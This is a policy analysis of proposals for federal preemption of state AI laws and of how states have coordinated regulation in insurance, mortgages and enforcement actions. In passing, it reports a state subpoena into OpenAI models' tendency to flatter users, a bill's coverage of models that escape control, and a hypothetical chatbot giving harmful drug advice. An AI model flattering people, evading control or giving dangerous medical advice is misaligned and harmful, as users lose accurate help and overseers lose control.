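The White House's March framework would have gone much further than the June order. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and to override state laws on developers' liability, without creating a new federal rule-making agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend concluded that the framework would end requirements in California and New York for companion chatbots to remind children that the chatbots are not people. States could still enforce general child-protection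 laws.

Republicans did not all agree on the details. Two days before the framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a draft of about 300 pages that differed from it on developers' liability and copyright, according to the National Law Review.

On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would have blocked California's training-data law and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. The draft would have "federalized" the safety laws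 for leading developers in California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal version.

After objections, the sponsors narrowed the override. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas, which are transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for children and states' control over their own purchases of AI. The advocacy group Public Knowledge now supports the bill because of this change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill's effect on existing state laws is ambiguous. It refers to "new" obligations, but the sponsors' summary says it targets the laws California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

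The federal rules would in some ways be stronger than the state laws they displaced. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would need an annual independent audit, which only Illinois requires among these states. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding. Fines for breaking the audit and reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. State attorneys general who opted in could receive developers' reports and sue to enforce those rules.

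But the bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes them as the draft's best-designed part. Under the bill, an employee could confidentially report a safety incident to the government but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

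### Floor, ceiling or split

Some of these proposals would set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. Others would set a ceiling, a national standard that states may not exceed. Still others would divide subjects between Washington and the states, usually by putting the development of AI under federal law and its use under state law.

In the earlier example of ten equal states, nine limited harm to 1 user in 1,000 and one allowed 2, so the service harmed 1,100 of its million users. If Congress set a standard of 1.5 in 1,000 as a floor, it would tighten the rule only in the lax state, and the total would fall to 1,050. As a ceiling, the same standard would also loosen the rule in the nine strict states, and the total would rise to 1,500. If Congress instead chose the strict standard, both designs would bring the total down to 1,000. The difference between a floor and a ceiling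 matters most when Congress sets a weak standard.

Suppose the California company in the earlier example updates its health chatbot, and the new version tells some patients to stop taking their blood-pressure drugs. Within a month, people in Ohio, Pennsylvania and New York are in the hospital.

Under a federal floor, the company would have to meet Congress's testing and reporting requirements in all three states, and New York could require more. Ohioans would gain protection even if their legislature had never passed a law on medical chatbots. But rules would still differ between states, so a floor does little for companies that want a single rulebook. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective. For example, a ban on chatbots discussing drug doses would protect patients from bad advice, but might leave some who cannot reach a doctor with no advice at all.

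The effect of a ceiling would depend on what Congress requires. If federal law required only a warning that the chatbot is not a doctor, a company could comply by displaying one, and Ohio could not respond to the injuries by requiring tests before each update. Preemption proposals often preserve "generally applicable" laws, which do not single out AI. Under such a proposal, Ohio's attorney general could still sue over deceptive advertising. Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies would probably survive too, because it relies on an old law against practising medicine without a licence. Illinois's ban on AI therapy would be more vulnerable because it is written specifically for AI.

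A split fits how AI reaches the public, since a developer usually builds one model for the whole country and a clinic uses it on local patients. But the chatbot's flaw arose in development and caused injuries in use. Ohio could forbid its clinics to use the chatbot, but a rule requiring the company to test each new version looks like regulation of development. If patients use the company's own app, the company is both developer and deployer, and a court would have to decide which kind of rule Ohio had written.

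The FRONTIER Act is a narrow version of a split and would do little for these patients. It covers risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with certain weapons, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Bad advice about blood pressure fits none of these categories, however many people it injures, so the company would not have to report the injuries to the new federal regulator. Ohio would keep its power to act but would still have no one who can test a medical model.

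### The case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, emphasises the benefits of a single market. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so more than 90 per cent of the saving depends on the assumption that state laws substantially slow adoption. Companies do incur costs in working out how several states' rules apply to one product, but this figure does not measure them.

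Scarce expertise is a better reason for federal rules. Few people can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities, and having fifty states compete to hire them would be wasteful. Colorado budgeted for less than half of one employee to enforce its AI act. Trahan's office argued that the June draft's standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers would work better at the federal level.

A federal law does not create that expertise by itself. The FRONTIER Act would put an under secretary of commerce in charge of writing the rules and licensing the private organisations that assess developers. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. Yet *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the position in one line of its definitions.

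National security is the best argument for preemption, at least for the most powerful models. Trahan and Obernolte both presented their June draft partly as a response to the dangers of advanced AI. A model stolen because of one state's lax rules could do damage in all the others, and the federal government has intelligence that states lack. These are good reasons for Washington to regulate how developers secure and test the most powerful models, but not to take over rules about how landlords, insurers or therapy apps use AI.

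### The case against removing state rules

Preemption can end state rules the day it takes effect, while a federal replacement may take years. The Drug Enforcement Administration took 18 years to create the telemedicine registration that Congress provided for in 2008. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" because state lawmakers have acted on technology while Congress has stalled.

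Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a useful test, and the 2025 moratorium clearly fails it. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing, because it mostly displaces state rules on subjects it regulates itself.

A federal replacement also needs someone to enforce it. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) complained in March that the administration had cut and weakened consumer protection agencies while asking Congress to replace state rules. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by letting state attorneys general sue, which would help if a federal office were short of staff or reluctant to act.

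Opponents of preemption can overstate what would be lost, since Colorado's 2024 act never took effect and no study has shown that a state AI law has reduced harm. But this lack of evidence is a weak argument for stopping the states now, because preemption would end many of the experiments that could provide it.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They take control in January and plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centres, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026).

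The outgoing Congress is unlikely to settle the matter before it ends in early January. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed by January will expire, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs.

On November 19, Trahan's office published an outline that changes the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws into a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. The full text was not yet public at the end of November. Also on November 19, another bipartisan group of House members published its own outline, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

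Trump can veto any of these bills. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members if everyone voted.

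Neither party can decide the question alone. A ceiling would need the support of Democrats, who from January will control which bills get a vote. A floor would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

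## Which ways of coordinating states have worked?

Congress has twice threatened a federal takeover to make states license people in a similar way, first for insurance agents in 1999 and then for mortgage staff in 2008. Each time it set a deadline and named the federal body that would step in if states missed it. Most states met both deadlines, but the 2008 law worked much better.

### Insurance agents and the 2002 deadline

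In the 1990s, an insurance agent in Columbus who wanted to sell policies in Indiana and Kentucky needed a licence from each state, and the requirements differed. According to NAIC's *Producer Licensing*, this took agents and state insurance departments a lot of time and money.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a federal law on financial services, gave states until November 12, 2002, to coordinate their licensing of insurance agents. At least 29 jurisdictions had to adopt either uniform licensing rules or reciprocity, under which Indiana would license an agent from Ohio without checking her qualifications again. Otherwise a new body, the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers, would oversee licensing across state lines.

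By June 2001, 25 legislatures had passed reciprocal laws, most of them close copies of an NAIC model (Insurance Journal, 2001). By September 2002, the NAIC had certified 35 states (Insurance Journal, 2002). Because the NAIC represents the state regulators, the states were in effect judging whether they had done enough to avoid federal oversight.

California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania had not acted. Together they had nearly 30 per cent of the market, according to a brokers' trade group cited in PropertyCasualty360's *Agency Licensing Reform Battle Is Far From Complete* (2002). The law counted jurisdictions regardless of size, so once 29 had acted, the rest faced no penalty for staying out. Congress set up the national association anyway in 2015, according to NAIC's *State Licensing Handbook*.

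### Mortgage staff and the 2009 deadline

Many people blamed uneven state licensing for part of the mortgage crisis, according to Orrick's *SAFE, or Out?* (2012). In July 2008 Congress passed the SAFE Act, which covers loan originators, the people who take home loan applications and negotiate the terms. Each state had one year to license them under national standards, or two if its legislature met only every other year, according to NAFCU's *The S.A.F.E. Act (Nationwide Mortgage Licensing System and Registry)*. If a state didn't, the federal housing department, HUD, would run a licensing system for it, according to HUD's *SAFE Mortgage Licensing Act* (2011).

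States could comply easily because their regulators had already built much of what the law required. The regulators had launched a shared online licensing system in January 2008, and wrote a model law that the housing department confirmed would meet the federal minimum standards. Those standards include 20 hours of training, a national test, a credit report and an FBI background check, according to *NMLS At 15 Years*, a history by the state bank supervisors' association (CSBS), whose subsidiary runs the system.

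By August 8, 2009, 48 states and Washington, D.C., had passed the necessary laws, according to National Mortgage News' *SAFE Act adopted in 48 states*. Hawaii became the last state to join the shared system in October 2010, less than 34 months after the system launched, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Hawaii Becomes the Last State to Join the NMLS* (2010).

The main difference from 1999 is that every state had to meet the deadline itself, so California could not rely on 29 others to act. The crisis probably helped too, since few legislators in 2009 wanted to defend lightly regulated mortgage lenders.

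The system gives each loan originator a single identification number that is used in every state. If Arizona disciplines him and he then applies in Ohio, Ohio's regulator and his customers can see the record. The weak point is that bank employees only have to register and do not take the test, so a borrower's protection depends partly on what kind of lender she chooses.

### Uniform laws that states could ignore

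States have also tried to coordinate without any federal threat. Since 1892, the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, has drafted laws for state legislatures to adopt. In 1999 it approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract or signature is not invalid merely because it is electronic. Every state except New York has enacted it, and New York has its own law on the subject.

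The other was the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which set rules for software licences. Consumer groups and libraries objected that it favoured software sellers, and only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. Because a company anywhere could write Virginia's law into its contracts, Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia passed laws to stop companies from using such clauses to avoid the law of the customer's own state.

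The electronic signature law had few opponents, since buyers and sellers both wanted valid contracts. It also had a federal fallback, because in 2000 Congress made electronic signatures valid nationwide and let states replace most of the federal rule by adopting the uniform act. The software law divided buyers and sellers and had no federal fallback.

This suggests that many states could adopt a uniform AI law on matters such as the format of an incident report, but a uniform law on who pays when a chatbot injures someone would probably meet the same resistance as the software law.

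### Attorneys general acting together

State attorneys general can cooperate without new legislation. Each relies on their own state's consumer-protection law, and they share evidence and the cost of experts. Their largest recent case was against Meta. States sued in 2023, alleging that the company designed features that kept children using Facebook and Instagram compulsively, and that it misled the public about the risks.

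Meta settled in August 2026, eight days into the trial, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The agreement, which needed court approval, covers 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor with wide access to the company can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

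The settlement also gives Meta a reason to want the same rules for its rivals. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour. Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion, plus $5 billion if rivals adopt similar protections (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). Meta quickly urged its competitors to do so (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

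Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not on the list. Texas made its own agreement, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Eastman (2026) reported in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* that Florida's attorney general called the multistate settlement a "weak payoff attempt".

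Cooperation against AI companies is less advanced. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI in June 2026. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that their subpoena sought information about health data, minors, older users and the tendency of OpenAI's models to flatter people.

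At least ten states have sued OpenAI so far, all in separate lawsuits. Florida sued in June, eight more states sued on October 14, each in its own courts, and California sued in November over the Hugging Face break-in. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, explains that the eight states that sued in October coordinated their complaints but wanted local juries. Seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general.

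The eight states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Arizona also alleges that the company offers unlicensed and often inaccurate medical advice. This claim resembles the Ohio blood-pressure case, and Arizona did not need a new AI law to make it. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

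The suits also ask for orders that could halt OpenAI's advanced testing until it adds safeguards. A developer cannot pause testing of a single national model for Iowa alone, so one state's judge could affect users everywhere. Ten courts could also order different safeguards. The Meta settlement avoided that problem for the states that joined it.

Attorneys general can move quickly when a case is already before one court. Two days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, 40 of them asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). But the company had already been running its chatbots for years, so the request came too late to prevent the original harm.

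### The privacy regulators' consortium

Privacy regulators have made their cooperation more permanent. In April 2025, eight of them signed a memorandum creating the Consortium of Privacy Regulators. They agreed to meet regularly, share legal and technical expertise, and coordinate investigations, according to Skadden's *Eight-State Consortium of Privacy Regulators Marks Shift Toward Coordinated Enforcement* (2025).

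Vermont became the twelfth member of the Consortium of Privacy Regulators in August 2026. California has two members, so the consortium covers 11 states. Each member enforces its own state's law, and they coordinate cases only "as appropriate", according to CalPrivacy's *State Collaboration Continues Growing as Vermont Joins Consortium of Privacy Regulators* (2026). Texas, one of the most active enforcers of privacy law, does not belong.

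CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency, says cooperation is possible because the members' laws give people similar rights, such as the right to delete their data and to stop its sale. State AI laws have less in common. For example, Connecticut and Colorado could easily investigate a hiring tool together, but Texas would first have to look for an intent to discriminate.

It is hard to tell how much the consortium has achieved. When Vermont joined, CalPrivacy listed only Californian enforcement cases. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *As privacy probes grow more contentious, states warn of more enforcement* that three leading privacy regulators said that same month that companies were becoming less cooperative and dragging out investigations.

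### Nine methods compared

The table compares these methods with the ones that states use for nurses, doctors and insurers.

| Method | Time to reach most states | What binds a member | How a violation in one state reaches the others | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model law | One year for insurance pricing after 1945; never for the 1999 software law | Its own statute, which it can amend | No automatic route | Legislatures can rewrite or ignore the text |
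| Model bulletin (insurers' AI) | Not yet; 24 states after 29 months | Existing insurance law | No automatic route | It creates no new duties |
| Accreditation (insurance departments) | Under 15 years; all but New York by 2005 | Other states stop relying on its examinations if it loses accreditation | Departments share examination reports | Every state passes, so weak ones are hard to identify |
| Mutual recognition (nurses) | About 17 years | A contract between states | A restriction by the home state applies in every member state | The home state can be slow to act |
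| Expedited licensure (doctors) | Under 10 years; 44 states by 2026 | A contract between states | Suspension in one state triggers suspension in the others, sometimes only for 90 days | California and New York stayed out |
| Single product filing (life insurance) | Under 15 years; 45 states by 2021 | A contract, with a right to opt out of standards | No automatic route; each state polices sales | A state can leave at once, as South Carolina did |
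| Shared database (mortgage staff) | Under 3 years for all 50 | State laws that meet a federal minimum | Regulators see one disciplinary record | Bank employees only register |
| Joint enforcement (Meta) | About 3 years from lawsuit to settlement with 47 states | Each state chooses whether to join; the settlement binds the company | States share evidence, and one settlement covers them all | It comes after the harm |
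| Federal deadline | Under 3 years for insurance agents; about 1 year for mortgage staff | The threat of a federal takeover | Depends on the system the states build | In 1999, four large states could stay out |

### Why states joined

Most of the stronger methods include a common record. Insurance departments read the same company accounts, and mortgage regulators see the same disciplinary history. Without such a record, even states with identical laws may not know that another state has found a problem.

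Making one supervisor responsible also helps, but mainly where inspections are expensive. Iowa examines an Iowa insurer so that Ohio doesn't have to, and a single auditor will check Meta's compliance. The mortgage system spread to every state without a lead supervisor because test results and criminal records are cheap to check.

A federal threat seems to explain the fastest results, and fear of federal control also pushed insurance regulators into accreditation. But states have coordinated without such a threat. They reached the Meta settlement without the federal government's participation (Wilts, Vasant and colleagues, 2026, *Meta settlement marks latest state success, independent of US government*), and the physicians' compact reached 44 states without a federal ultimatum. A threat may not be enough either, since the 1999 deadline did not get four of the largest states to act.

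The better explanation is that states join when staying out would hurt them more than joining. California and New York are the hardest test because their markets are so large that companies will accept separate rules there. Both stayed out of the compacts for nurses, doctors and insurance products, where they had little to lose by refusing. They did join the mortgage system, where the alternative was federal licensing, and the Meta settlement, which will pay California at least $1.5 billion. Accreditation fits this explanation less well, since New York held out until 2009 despite the risk to its insurers.

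Lowering the cost of joining also seems to work, as when the physicians' compact let states keep their licence fees. But the cases are few, and some of the successes followed a crisis, so the evidence for this pattern is only suggestive.

### Who would keep the AI incident record?

AEI describes the incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require. These reports cover catastrophic risks and would usually leave out bad advice about blood-pressure drugs. Ohio's medical board has no national record to search when it receives a complaint.

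In the earlier example of 500 dangerous mistakes a year, a shared record would put all the reports in one place instead of leaving about ten with each state. Each report would need the model's name and version so that officials could tell whether an update had caused the problem. Developers may never hear of an injury, so clinics and patients would also need to be able to file reports.

The mortgage system is the best precedent for running such a record, because state regulators control it through their own association. AI regulators have no equivalent association. Attorneys general have set up a bipartisan AI task force that could be a reasonable host, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI and Microsoft support the task force. Fees from developers could pay for the record, as insurers' filing fees help pay for the NAIC. The states would also need to agree on confidentiality, since a company will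 report less if any state's open-records law could expose its trade secrets.

### Which state would examine a model for the rest?

Suppose ten companies each sell a medical chatbot in every state, and a proper examination of each chatbot takes four specialists two months. Fifty states working separately would need 4,000 months of specialists' time. If one state examined each chatbot for all the others, the total would be 80 months. A second state could repeat two of the ten examinations to check for leniency, which would add 16 months.

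States with qualified staff would have to take turns doing the job, as states do with bank examinations. Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits of the largest developers could save those states some work, though the states would still need further tests for medical advice.

The closest thing to a shared examination so far is the NAIC's twelve-state trial of AI questions for insurers. But each state examines insurers for itself, and none examines a developer's model on behalf of the others.

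### What would a state lose by refusing?

At present a state would lose almost nothing by refusing to contribute. Few states examine AI models, so most have no examinations that other states could stop trusting, as they can with an unaccredited insurance department's. Members could withhold their incident records and examination reports from states that refused. That would be a real loss, but a limited one, because if members forced a developer to fix a dangerous model, people in the other states would usually benefit too.

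Congress could press states to coordinate by setting a deadline like those of 1999 and 2008. It might give states two years to start reporting AI incidents to a shared record, and have a federal agency collect the reports in any state that did not. If Congress preferred a national threshold for participation, it should count people instead of states. A threshold of 80 per cent of the market would not have been met in 2002, because the four largest holdouts had nearly 30 per cent.

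Recent preemption proposals, by contrast, gave states no reason to cooperate. The 2025 moratorium and the June 2026 draft, which eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) describes, would have blocked state rules regardless of what the states did.

### Proposals for an AI compact

As of December 2026, no interstate compact on AI appears to be in force or before a legislature. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "compact" to mean a bargain in which the federal government sets strong standards and states keep their authority.

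Governors have come closest to a common position. On November 22, a bipartisan council of the National Governors Association, whose leaders include Utah's Spencer Cox, called for independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents. The council would leave national risks to the federal government and have states protect their residents and govern how people use AI (Stanciuc, *‘Humans must stay in control’*, 2026). In September, 23 states had also urged Congress to regulate AI (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026). Both groups asked Congress to act, but neither statement commits any state to sharing anything.

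If states did write an AI compact, every legislature would have to pass any change to it, as with the nurse compact. The text should therefore fix only the lasting parts, such as who reports incidents and who examines models, and let a commission update the tests. But the more the commission could decide, the greater the risk of a challenge like the one in Colorado over life insurance.
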